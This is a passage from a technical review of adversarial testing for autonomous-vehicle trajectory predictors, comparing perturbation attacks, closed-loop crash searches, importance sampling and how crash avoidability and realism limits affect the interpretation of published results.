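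Researchers disagree about what such results mean for real traffic. Some of the altered drives are physically impossible for a car, and some forecasts count as errors although they fit the altered motion quite well. When one experiment allowed only drivable motion, the error fell from 4 metres to 1 metre or less. On recordings of real roundabouts, however, the same predictor's error was 5 metres even under strict rules.

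### Shifting a vehicle's past positions

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that later studies use as their baseline. The team tested the predictors GRIP++, FQA and Trajectron++ on 100 scenes from each of three datasets, nuScenes and Apolloscape for city traffic and NGSIM for highways. Their program could move each past position of one vehicle by up to 1 metre, about the free space on either side of a car in the middle of its lane.

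ADE and FDE don't measure direction, so Zhang and colleagues added four objectives that do. Each is the average deviation of the forecast in one direction:

$$D_r=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat y(t)-y(t)\big)\cdot r(t)$$

Here r(t) is a unit vector that points left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the vehicle's real direction of travel. A forecast that deviates to the left can look like a lane change, and one that deviates forwards can look like acceleration.

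On average, ADE rose by 167% and FDE by 150%. In 62% of cases the deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, or half a lane width, which Zhang and colleagues consider enough to change what the ego vehicle does. This threshold is sensible for sideways errors but very low for errors along the lane, because a car at 50 km/h covers 1.85 metres in about 0.13 seconds.

Shifts of up to 20 centimetres still raised ADE by 86% on Apolloscape, compared with 239% for shifts of up to 1 metre. The error was harder to sustain over time. When a single altered drive had to mislead every forecast for three seconds, ADE rose by 142%, and the share of deviations above half a lane fell from 54% to 22%. Successive forecasts use overlapping stretches of the past, so a position that misleads one may not mislead the next. The three-second result is more relevant because a driving system makes several forecasts per second.

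In one case study, a car in the next lane drove straight on, but the forecast showed it cutting in. The planning rules then called for braking at 12 m/s², which is harder than an ordinary car can brake. The predicted collision was a false positive, and a search for the largest forecasting error may find false alarms like this just as readily as missed collisions.

In a pedestrian study from the same year, *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2022) deliberately sought false alarms. They searched for small changes that make a model forecast collisions between people, although a predictor for crowds should have learned that people avoid each other. Zhang and colleagues object that the study does not cover how such errors would affect the safety of a real system.

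### White-box and black-box searches

Zhang and colleagues ran two versions of their search. The white-box version used the predictor's gradients, through projected gradient descent. The black-box version worked without them, using particle swarm optimisation, in which ten candidate alterations move around the space of permitted changes and drift towards the best one found so far. On Apolloscape both versions raised the error by similar amounts, but the white-box version made smaller alterations.

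The likely reason is that the search space is small. An Apolloscape scene contains six past positions with two coordinates each, so the program has only 12 numbers to adjust. An image has many thousands, which makes a search without gradients much harder. Keeping a predictor's internals secret therefore gives little protection against this kind of search.

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs even less access to the prediction model. Each query returns only yes or no, depending on whether the forecast has moved past a chosen threshold. The program starts with a random alteration that returns a yes, then moves back towards the recorded drive, mixing in random sideways steps and keeping a step only if the answer is still yes. The result is a small alteration that just crosses the threshold.

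The experiments tested GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 scenes each from nuScenes and Apolloscape, with a budget of 1,000 queries per scene. One goal was to make a vehicle appear to turn, speed up or slow down, which required a deviation of 2 metres sideways or 3 metres lengthwise. This worked in 76% to 81% of cases for predictors without a road map and in 41% for Trajectron++ with one. The other goal was to increase the average displacement error, which rose by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2.

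That factor depends heavily on the thresholds. On Apolloscape, the target was an ADE of 3.5 metres, and the program reached 4.2 to 4.7 metres. On nuScenes, the target was 7.5 metres, and the program reached about 8.2 metres for the predictors without a map. For Trajectron++ with a map, the average ADE was only 4.05 metres. If this average covers all the scenes, at least 46% of those searches must have fallen short of the 7.5-metre target.

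An outsider couldn't get these yes-or-no answers from a vehicle on the road, because computing them requires both the forecast and the path the other vehicle takes afterwards. At best, the outsider could guess the forecast from how the ego vehicle drives. The experiment still shows that a search can succeed without gradients or exact error values.

### Limits taken from data and limits taken from vehicles

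To keep the altered drives realistic, Zhang and colleagues required speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes to stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset. Cao and colleagues point out in *AdvDO* that these limits are too loose, because nuScenes contains accelerations above 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. Small errors in the recorded positions probably produce these values.

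Cao and colleagues altered acceleration and curvature instead, as the false-negative search later did. Because nuScenes has only two positions per second, their program first reconstructs a denser trajectory that passes through the recorded points and is consistent with a vehicle model. They compared their method with the position search, run once with its original limits and once with limits taken from real vehicles. The table gives the resulting ADE in metres on the 150 nuScenes validation scenes.

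| Predictor | Recorded drives | Position search, dataset limits | Position search, vehicle limits | AdvDO, present state fixed | AdvDO, starting state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

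With the dataset limits, 9% to 14% of the drives from the position search needed tighter turns than a car can make. With the vehicle limits, none did, but the search then raised the error by at most 3%.

Drivable changes can still cause large forecasting errors. AdvDO's changes were drivable and raised the error by 70% to 85%. The position search, by contrast, handles strict limits poorly. If one time step breaks a limit, the program shrinks the whole alteration until none does, so a single bad step can cancel useful changes elsewhere. Cao and colleagues also gave the search 30 rounds of optimisation, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used up to 100.

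*SA-Attack* (2024) keeps the shifts of position but fits a drivable path through them. Its path-tracking method keeps steering towards a point a fixed distance ahead, so the path suits the car's speed. Li and colleagues argue against fixed limits during the search, because they think rigid limits make the program settle on poor solutions and limits that suit a highway don't suit an intersection. They rely on small alterations to keep the motion plausible, but they count a case as a success only if the finished drive also passes a check against SA-Attack's vehicle model.

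### What the errors did to two planners

AdvDO also includes simulated drives in which one of two planners used the misleading forecasts. One planner followed fixed rules and kept to the middle of the lane. The other used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly computes the best way to drive for a short time ahead. Each either followed a single plan for six seconds or made a new plan every half second.

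With a single plan, the rule-based planner collided in 26 of 150 scenes and the MPC planner in 10. With replanning, they collided in 12 and 7 scenes. The MPC planner also left the road in 43 scenes with a single plan and in 23 with replanning. Updating the forecasts and plans evidently prevented many of the crashes, even though the altered drives in the replanning runs were designed to cause errors in several consecutive forecasts.

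These numbers are hard to interpret for two reasons. Cao and colleagues give no collision count for the unaltered drives, so it is unclear how many crashes the planners would have had anyway. The surrounding traffic also followed its recorded paths and could not react. In one illustrated crash, the ego vehicle stops because of a wrong forecast and is hit by the car behind, whereas a real driver in that car might have braked.

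### Errors that start in the sensors or the map

In the experiments above, the other vehicle drives the altered path. The perception stage can also give a predictor a false history of a vehicle's motion when the vehicle is doing nothing unusual. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Lou, Zhu and colleagues studied how disturbed lidar readings of a parked car lead to a false track and then a false forecast.

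A year later, Yu, Han and colleagues, in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, extended this to errors that persist over several sensor readings. They selected 50 suitable scenes from nuScenes by hand. With the new method, the forecast showed the parked car colliding with the ego vehicle in 64% of the scenes, compared with 42% with the earlier method and none without interference. Averaged over four successive forecasts, the rates were 53% for the new method and 26% for the earlier one.

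These are again false-positive collisions, since the parked car stayed where it was. They shifted the ego vehicle's planned path by 2.4 metres on average, which could mean a sudden swerve or stop on a real road. When Yu and colleagues applied the same disturbances to a different predictor, AgentFormer, the collision rate dropped from 64% to 26%.

Errors in the map can also make forecasts worse. Zheng (2023), in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map Based Attacks*, reports that small changes to the map raised forecasting errors on nuScenes by 29% to 110%, and that the method also works without knowledge of the predictor. A correct map, by contrast, lowered Trajectron++'s ADE on altered drives by 31% in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, and roughly halved the success rate of DTP-Attack. Another driver cannot change the map, so using it makes the forecast depend less on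 that driver's exact movements.

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used live sensor data from an Audi Q8 test vehicle at three real intersections. Its three models had average errors below 8 centimetres on normal inputs. After ten rounds of projected gradient descent, their error at the end of the forecast horizon was 5.2 to 8.0 metres. The models' outputs did not control the car. The models also forecast the car's own path instead of another road user's, so the result applies only indirectly to trajectory prediction.

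The sensor data were real, but a sensor or another driver would not necessarily cause the perturbations. The models' input consists of 97 numbers, including the car's speed, the shape of the lane and the positions of nearby objects. The program could change each number by up to 0.05 in its own unit, which is 5 centimetres for a position. If lane curvature is in the usual unit of one per metre, a change of 0.05 bends a straight road into a circle with a radius of 20 metres. The program could also alter the entries that record whether an object exists. An error of 8 metres under these conditions is little evidence of how ordinary measurement noise affects the forecasts. The test would be far more informative if each quantity had its own limit, based on how accurately the sensors measure it.

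### The same drives with possible and impossible motion

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues compared several of these methods on the left-turn drives from their false-negative experiment, again with Trajectron++ as the predictor. These are their results for the search that maximises ADE, with the limit on the distance between altered and recorded positions at the same moment:

| Method | ADE | Largest shift of the past, averaged over drives | Average acceleration | Average curvature |
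|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | 0.115 m | none | 0.5 m/s² | 0.006 m⁻¹ |
| Shifted positions | 4.045 m | 0.77 m | 53.4 m/s² | 20.9 m⁻¹ |
| Shifted positions, dataset limits | 3.073 m | 0.71 m | 49.4 m/s² | 20.1 m⁻¹ |
| Altered controls | 1.030 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.006 m⁻¹ |
| Altered controls, future path also limited | 0.250 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.005 m⁻¹ |

An acceleration of 53 m/s² is more than five times that of gravity, and a curvature of 20 per metre gives a turning radius of 5 centimetres. The average acceleration exceeded 30 m/s² for every objective tested with shifted positions. The dataset limits from Zhang and colleagues hardly helped, partly because the left-turn recordings include several crashes with extreme values.

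The predictor could be wrong by 4 metres on such inputs without having a flaw. In these drives, the target vehicle either turned left or waited at the intersection. If the last position of a stationary car jumps by 0.77 metres within a tenth of a second, the car appears to be moving at 7.7 m/s. A predictor that simply extended this motion over the next 1.2 seconds would have an ADE of nearly 6 metres.

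The ADE search lowered the predicted collision rate from 1.5% to 0.7% when it shifted positions, but raised it to 2.1% when it altered controls with a limited future. A large error in metres is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecast will miss a collision.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older experiments because its time steps are so short. Moving a single position by a distance d requires an acceleration of

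$$a=\frac{2d}{\Delta t^2}$$

at that moment. For a shift of 10 centimetres this is 20 m/s² with ten positions per second, but only 0.8 m/s² with two. Zhang and colleagues used data with two or five positions per second, so the enormous accelerations in the left-turn test don't describe their drives. The 9% to 14% of impossible curves that Cao and colleagues found in nuScenes are a better estimate for data of that kind. Most of those drives at least stayed within the curvature limit.

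### Comparing a forecast with a future that the car cannot reach

The forecasting error can be meaningless even when the altered past is drivable. All these searches compare the forecast from the altered past with the future in the original recording, but a car that has driven differently may no longer be able to follow that future.

Suppose that in the recording, the driver waiting to turn left rolls towards the line at 2 m/s and stops within the last metre, with a gentle deceleration of 2 m/s². In the altered version, the car reaches the same point at 5 m/s and would have to brake at 12.5 m/s² to stop within a metre, which ordinary tyres can't do. A good predictor forecasts that the car will slide over the line into the ego vehicle's lane. This forecast is correct and a planner should brake for it, but its ADE is large because the recorded car stopped.

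The 0.9-metre limit on the future path, which Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues left out of the false-negative search, is meant to prevent this. If a change to the past leaves the car no drivable path within that limit, the program has to discard that change. In the left-turn example, the car could arrive a little faster than in the recording, but only if it could still stop near the line.

With this rule, ADE fell from 1.03 to 0.25 metres. But the rule also made the program change the past much less, with the largest shift falling from 84 to 15 centimetres, so the drop in ADE doesn't measure how much of the error came from unreachable futures. In all eight control-based searches for a large ADE or FDE, with and without the rule, the average error grew by roughly 0.9 to 1.2 metres for every metre of shift.

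A perfect predictor could produce much the same pattern. If a car starts 50 centimetres ahead of its recorded position and then drives on as before, a flawless forecast of its path is 50 centimetres away from the recorded future at every step. So most of the remaining error, both the 1.03 and the 0.25 metres, may come from the shifted starting point. The published averages aren't enough to tell, but they give little reason to think that Trajectron++ made serious mistakes in these drives.

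The AdvDO results are consistent with this. When Cao and colleagues fixed the car's state at the moment of the forecast, which kept the starting point in place and the recorded future reachable, the error rose by 15% to 32%. It rose by 70% to 85% when they fixed only the state at the start of the car's past trajectory. The smaller increase is the more trustworthy measure of how far a misleading past can distort a forecast, though the stricter rule also left the program fewer ways to mislead the predictor.

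No comparison can be entirely valid, because the altered past never happened and nobody knows what the driver would have done next. A better score would measure the distance from the forecast to the nearest path that the altered car could still drive. Any physically possible forecast would score zero, so the score would catch only gross errors, but they would be real forecasting errors.

### The case for searching for the worst

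Zhang and colleagues defend their search as a way to discover "the worst but realistic cases of prediction", which are too rare in ordinary recordings to wait for. They also argue that the altered drives are not so strange, because real drivers sometimes brake and accelerate unevenly too. When they tried to detect altered drives by how much the acceleration varied, the test caught 88% of them but also flagged 27% of the normal ones. In a study for AdvDO, human judges thought only about 4% of the altered drives broke traffic rules.

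This is a good argument for searching, but the result is not a bound on the worst case. Let F be the set of changes that a real car could make, P the larger set that the program may try, e(δ) the error after a change δ, and ê the largest error that the program found. Then

$$\hat e\le\max_{\delta\in P}e(\delta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\delta\in F}e(\delta)\le\max_{\delta\in P}e(\delta)$$

Neither ê nor the worst realistic error can exceed the same maximum, but ê may be larger than the worst realistic error if the program found an error that no real car could cause, or smaller if it missed a worse one that a real car could cause. If the program tries only changes in F, ê is a lower limit on the worst realistic error. Guaranteeing an upper limit would require a mathematical proof about the predictor, which this kind of search does not provide.

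Defenders also point to transfer, where an alteration computed for one predictor also increases the error of another. Zhang and colleagues found this for 90% of alterations. When FQA was the second predictor, its error was 61% to 65% of the error on the first. The figure was about 40% for GRIP++ and about 16% for Trajectron++. Cao and colleagues found transfer rates of at least 77% between versions of the same predictor with and without a map. If several predictors fail on the same input, they may share a weakness that replacing one with another won't remove.

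Transfer can also occur without a shared weakness. If a stationary car seems to jump forwards at 7.7 m/s, any good predictor will forecast that it keeps moving, so all of the forecasts will be far from the recorded future. Transfer is evidence of a shared weakness only if the altered drive is possible and the car could still follow the recorded future afterwards.

Impossible motion may still be worth testing, because the predictor receives the perception stage's output, not the true motion. nuScenes, for example, contains accelerations above 20 m/s², although no car drove that way. If a tracking error makes a parked car appear to lurch forwards, the real car can still stay parked, and it is fair to compare the forecast with what the car really does. Such a test should take its limits from the errors that sensors and tracking software make, not from what a car's tyres and steering allow. Schumann,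 Hagenus and colleagues reply that a simple filter could detect impossible motion. If so, the test should include the filter.

The strongest evidence that drivable changes can cause serious failures comes from the roundabout recordings in the smoothing study by Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues. They altered the controls while keeping the manoeuvre the same and limiting the shift to 25 centimetres. Trajectron++'s average displacement error rose from 0.116 to 4.989 metres. That is about 20 times the shift limit, so a moved starting point cannot explain it. Raising the limit to 1 metre increased the error only to 6.335 metres, so most of the increase had already occurred at 25 centimetres, the smallest limit.

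Under the same rules, the error of the other predictor, ADAPT, rose only from 0.537 to 0.655 metres. On the left-turn drives, however, ADAPT was the less robust of the two. Its error rose by 0.70 metres under the 25-centimetre limit, while that of Trajectron++ rose by 0.19 metres. Evidently, a predictor that is robust in one kind of traffic may not be robust in another. Accuracy on unaltered drives did not predict robustness either. An ordinary benchmark on the roundabout recordings would have favoured Trajectron++, whose error there was less than a quarter of ADAPT's.

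## Simulated drives with the whole planning system

A wrong forecast lasts only until the next one replaces it, often within a fifth of a second. Whether it leads to a crash depends on how soon a later forecast shows the danger, how hard the ego vehicle then brakes, and whether the other driver also reacts. Closed-loop simulation can include all of this, which tests of single forecasts leave out.

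Programs that search such simulations for crashes nearly always find some. In one 2026 experiment, a search made a commercial truck planner crash in 95% of runs, although 2,000 runs with random sensor errors had produced no crashes. Such figures are a poor guide to how often a planner would crash on real roads, because some of the crashes these programs find are ones no driver could have avoided, and others require an extremely improbable series of errors.

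### One drive with a new forecast every fifth of a second

In the left-turn example, suppose the ego vehicle approaches at 46 km/h while the target vehicle waits with its nose at the edge of the ego vehicle's lane. When the ego vehicle is 20 metres from the crossing path, the target vehicle sets off at 2 m/s². The driving system makes a new forecast and plan five times a second. The last column shows what happens if the ego vehicle starts to brake at 6 m/s² at that moment.

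| Time since the car set off | Distance it has moved | Its speed | Ego vehicle's distance from the crossing path | Result of braking from now on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0 cm | 0 m/s | 20.0 m | stops 6.5 m short |
| 0.2 s | 4 cm | 0.4 m/s | 17.5 m | stops 4.0 m short |
| 0.4 s | 16 cm | 0.8 m/s | 14.9 m | stops 1.4 m short |
| 0.6 s | 36 cm | 1.2 m/s | 12.4 m | hits the car at 13 km/h |
| 0.8 s | 64 cm | 1.6 m/s | 9.8 m | hits the car at 24 km/h |
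| 1.0 s | 100 cm | 2.0 m/s | 7.3 m | hits the car at 31 km/h |

Even a crude predictor that assumes the car will keep its present speed is enough to avoid the collision here. Its first two forecasts miss the collision, because at 0.4 m/s the car would reach the ego vehicle's path only after the ego vehicle had passed. The forecast at 0.4 seconds shows the collision while the ego vehicle can still stop, so two false negatives in a row do no harm. But if the planner waits for the next forecast to confirm the collision, the ego vehicle starts to brake at 0.6 seconds and hits the car.

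If the car sets off when the ego vehicle is only 15 metres away, the ego vehicle has about a tenth of a second to start braking. Braking on the forecast at 0.4 seconds then only lowers the impact speed from 46 to 24 km/h. Schumann and colleagues scored the forecasts in their left-turn experiment at about this point.

The turning driver can also prevent the crash by braking within the first 0.8 seconds and stopping short of the ego vehicle's path. A predictor that fails when the turning car follows a fixed path will therefore pass in a simulation where the driver looks up and brakes.

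Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a left turn like this with Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware failed 21 of 57 cases. In one, it needed to brake at more than 4.3 m/s² to avoid the turning car. It began braking within a second but never exceeded 3 m/s², so it crashed. Liu and colleagues trace only one fault to the predictor, and it made the ego vehicle too cautious. The predictor ignored traffic lights, so the ego vehicle stopped on green for a car facing a red light. A crash count alone therefore can't show how many crashes bad forecasts caused.

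### Searching with a learned traffic model

AdvSim, an early program for generating dangerous traffic, starts from a recorded scene and alters the accelerations of a few vehicles chosen in advance. The other vehicles don't adapt, so the altered ones have to avoid them, and the traffic can look odd. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2022) addressed this with STRIVE, which adjusts all the surrounding traffic together.

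STRIVE takes a map, an eight-second recorded scene and a driving system that it can run but not inspect. The driving system includes prediction, planning and control, and it receives the true positions of all vehicles, which excludes perception errors. The first two seconds of the scene stay as recorded. For the other six, a neural network trained on real traffic turns each vehicle's latent vector, a short list of numbers, into a drivable path. Vectors that are likely under this traffic model produce ordinary driving.

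The search repeats three steps. It turns the current vectors into paths, runs the driving system among them, and changes the vectors to lower the loss

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\delta_i(t)\,\lVert y_i(t)-\hat y_{\mathrm{ego}}(t)\rVert^2+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{prior}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{init}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{coll}}$$

Here yᵢ(t) is the position of vehicle i, and ŷ_ego(t) is the traffic model's imitation of the ego vehicle's path. The search needs this imitation because it can't compute gradients through the real system. The weights δᵢ(t) add up to one and are largest for the vehicle and the moment closest to a collision, so the attacker doesn't have to be chosen in advance. The other terms penalise unlikely driving, departures from the recorded scene, and collisions that don't involve the ego vehicle.

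Rempe and colleagues reduce the penalty for unlikely driving almost to zero for the attacker. They had to do this because their training data contain no collisions, and with the full penalty, vehicles rarely hit the ego vehicle. The attacker's path remains drivable, but the penalty mainly keeps the bystanders close to what the traffic model treats as normal behaviour.

Rempe and colleagues tested a rule-based system that replanned five times a second. It crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes and in 1.2% of the same scenes before they were altered. An ego vehicle that replayed its recorded path crashed in 43.7%. Cars cutting in collided with the replayed vehicle far more often than with the replanning system, which could react. Replanning had also reduced collisions in AdvDO. But the difference between 43.7% and 27.4% doesn't measure how many crashes replanning prevents, because the search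 built different scenes for each vehicle.

All these percentages refer to fewer than 500 scenes, which Rempe and colleagues selected from 1,200 because they looked likely to produce a useful collision. The scenes helped most in finding faults, and many of them exposed the system's inability to change lanes. Retuning the system on ordinary and dangerous scenes together lowered its crash rate in dangerous scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it in ordinary ones from 4.6% to 6.0%. A second group of settings, which the system used only when it detected danger, avoided that increase and lowered the rate in dangerous scenes to 54.3%.

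Later programs also try to keep the attacker believable. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a recurring trade-off in which searching only for crashes produces unrealistic driving, while strict realism makes crashes harder to find. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) criticises STRIVE for overly aggressive paths that leave the road, and starts instead from a plausible moment of impact. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) steers selected vehicles with a diffusion model, which builds traffic by gradually removing noise. In closed-loop simulation, the resulting cut-ins and sudden braking exposed failures that standard benchmarks had missed in several planners.

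### Adaptive stress testing

STRIVE searches for a crash near a recorded scene, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely crash under an explicit probability model. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents it as a general method and applies it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

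The method needs a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability model for everything the driving system doesn't control. In the crossing experiment, these were the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of them. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, chose both at every time step. Its reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian}\\ -10000-1000\,d & \text{if the run ends without a collision}\\ -\ln(1+M) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

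where d is the final distance between car and pedestrian, and M measures how unusual the chosen accelerations and errors are. Missing a collision costs so much that the program first learns to cause one, and the small penalties then push it towards less unusual ways of doing so. The probability model is thus the only realism constraint. Koren and colleagues used a simple one in which a pedestrian on average keeps walking straight ahead. The driving system ignored anyone who was not yet on the road, and the search duly found pedestrians who stepped off the kerb just in front of the car.

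Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, were the first to apply the method to a commercial driving system, the planner of a self-driving truck. In their simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the search adds errors to the car's position as the truck perceives it, so any forecast starts from incorrect past positions. When the car is 50 metres away, a typical error is 2 metres along the road.

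The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors, though that result alone is compatible with a true rate of up to about one crash in 670 runs. With adaptive stress testing, it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly kept the 30% of error sequences that brought the vehicles closest together and trained a diffusion model to produce more like them. With this method, the truck crashed in nine of 300 runs.

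Diffusion sampling's less impressive figure is more useful than the one from stress testing. Warner and colleagues report an average log-probability of about −2,870 for the errors from stress testing and −1,490 for those from diffusion sampling. If the runs were of similar length and the logarithms are natural ones, the stress-test errors were less likely by a factor of about 10^600. The stress-test search also kept repeating one pattern of failure. The probability model draws a new error at every step, but real tracking errors often persist for a while. A car that appears two metres too far away for a whole second may therefore be much more likely than the model implies.

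*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that, for eight autopilots, passing a hard test did not guarantee passing an easier one. A system that handles the worst cut-in a search can find may therefore still hit a car that cuts in more gently.

### Estimating how often rare crashes happen

One could estimate how often a system crashes by simulating ordinary traffic and counting the crashes. This takes about 1/(pε²) runs, where p is the probability of a crash per run and ε is the acceptable relative error. For a system that crashes once in 100,000 runs, an error of 10% requires about ten million runs.

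Importance sampling reduces the number by making dangerous events common and then correcting for it. Suppose that one waiting driver in 10,000 pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The simulation makes every second driver do so, and each resulting crash counts as only 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. If 100 crashes occur in 1,000 runs, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or two crashes per 100,000 encounters. In general,

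$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{crash in run } i]\;\frac{p_0(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where xᵢ stands for everything random in run i, p₀ is its probability in ordinary traffic and q its probability in the altered simulation. The realism constraint is p₀ itself. The search may produce any traffic it likes, but a crash that is nearly impossible in ordinary traffic adds almost nothing to the estimate.

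In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) learned p₀, the distribution of ordinary traffic behaviour, from recordings of a California highway. They then used an algorithm to refine the altered distribution, q, step by step. They defined a dangerous event as a near or actual collision, based on the time left before impact. Simulations drawn from q produced such events 2 to 20 times as often as simulations drawn from p₀.

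That gain does not count the runs needed to find q. For a system driving by lidar, 100,000 altered runs gave an estimate of 19.8 events per million with a standard error of 8.9, compared with a standard error of 14.1 for the same number of plain runs. But learning where to sample had taken another 500,000 runs, and plain sampling with the same total would have been more precise. For a system driving by camera, learning took only 20,000 runs, and the method still saved runs overall.

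*TeraSim* (2025), a newer traffic simulator built for this purpose, reports a much larger speed-up, by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Liu and colleagues used it to run Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. Autoware is a research platform, so this figure shouldn't be applied to commercial robotaxis.

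If q hardly ever produces some kind of crash, the estimate will probably leave that kind out, and the standard error will not reflect the omission. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) identifies this as a way importance sampling fails. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that ordinary failure searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. A search that has settled on one pattern, as the truck stress test did, would be a bad basis for an estimate.

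### Crashes that no driver could have avoided

A search that rewards every collision equally will find cars that box in the ego vehicle or ram it from behind, because crashes the vehicle cannot avoid are the easiest to cause. Even a perfect forecast would not have prevented these crashes, so they reveal nothing about the forecast being tested. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that mixing unavoidable crashes with avoidable ones undermines the conclusions of such tests.

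The size of the distortion varies greatly. Rempe and colleagues found a safe path for the ego vehicle in 86.8% of the crashes of their rule-based system. Counting only those crashes lowers its failure rate from 27.4% to 23.8%. To avoid four of the nine truck crashes from diffusion sampling, the truck would have had to brake harder than it could. In the pedestrian experiment in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019), most of the crashes from plain stress testing were not the car's fault. Typically, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car. When Corso and colleagues rewarded only crashes in which the car had broken formal rules for safe distances and proper reactions, the search found cases in which the car failed to stop for someone directly ahead.

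These results depend on what counts as avoidable. STRIVE fixes the attacker's path and then searches for an ego path that avoids it. Because the search uses hindsight, it can slow the ego vehicle three seconds before a waiting car pulls out, even if nothing at that time suggests that it will. Most of the concealed collisions in the left-turn experiment would probably count as solvable under this test, so the 86.8% may include many crashes that a careful human driver would also have had. The test can also miss avoidable collisions, because a failed search doesn't prove that no safe path exists.

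*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) tests whether a scene is solvable without hindsight. An expert driving program takes the ego vehicle's place, and the scene counts as solvable if the expert gets through, so the result depends on how good the expert is. Liu and colleagues compare the braking a scene demands with what human drivers have done in similar situations, and exclude scenes that demand braking outside that range. *SaFeR* (2026) restricts scenes to solvable ones while it generates traffic, using a learned estimate of the situations in which a collision can still be avoided.

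Whether a crash counts as avoidable can depend on the assumed reaction time. When the turning car sets off 15 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle must brake at 5.4 m/s² to avoid a collision if it reacts instantly, and at 9.4 m/s² if it reacts after half a second. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a braking limit of 6.5 m/s², which makes the crash avoidable in the first case but not the second. The paper describes its thresholds as heuristic.

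Some tests allow the other car to drive aggressively. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) counts a crash as a valid failure only if the other car kept a safe distance when it cut in or braked. It reports that adding a search over starting positions and speeds to reinforcement learning found 60% to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone. But its formula for a safe distance assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. For two cars at 90 km/h, the formula gives 10 metres, which the following car covers in 0.4 seconds. Many people would call a cut-in at that distance reckless.

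O'Kelly and colleagues reject this approach because any rule for assigning blame has exceptions and involves subjective judgement. They would count every crash and weight it by its probability, so an improbable attack hardly matters, whoever is at fault. This is the right way to measure a system's total risk on the road, since unavoidable crashes also hurt people. But it doesn't show engineers whether a better forecast would have helped. That requires some solvability test, even an imperfect one, and many programs still lack one. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) compares recent generators and lists a solution for the ego vehicle for STRIVE, but "none" for CounterScene.

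### Driving models without a separate forecast

An end-to-end model may not produce a forecast that can be compared with the other car's actual motion, but its plan can be. If following the plan would put both cars in the same place at the same time, the model has missed the collision in the sense that matters for safety.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this test to four such models in *Challenger*. Their program picks one vehicle in a recorded nuScenes scene and searches for a drivable path that brings it close to the ego vehicle without touching it. A second program then draws the altered scene as realistic video for six cameras. The table gives the share of planned paths that collide with something.

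| Model | Original scenes, redrawn | Altered scenes | Altered scenes, 1 s ahead | Altered scenes, 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.32% | 3.95% | 0.80% | 6.96% |
| VAD | 0.37% | 7.05% | 4.46% | 9.08% |
| SparseDrive | 0.16% | 1.03% | 0.03% | 2.43% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.16% | 1.67% | 0.07% | 3.65% |

Xu and colleagues report that collisions increased 8.6 to 26.1 times in the altered scenes compared with the original camera images. Redrawing alone made the models perform slightly worse, so the redrawn originals are the fairer baseline. Compared with those, the altered scenes had about 7 to 19 times as many collisions.

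For three of the models, few of these collisions occur in the first second of the plan. A car that replans several times a second would have had time to correct its course before most of the later ones, but this open-loop experiment can't show whether it would have done so. VAD's 4.46% at one second is more worrying because the car would have little time to correct.

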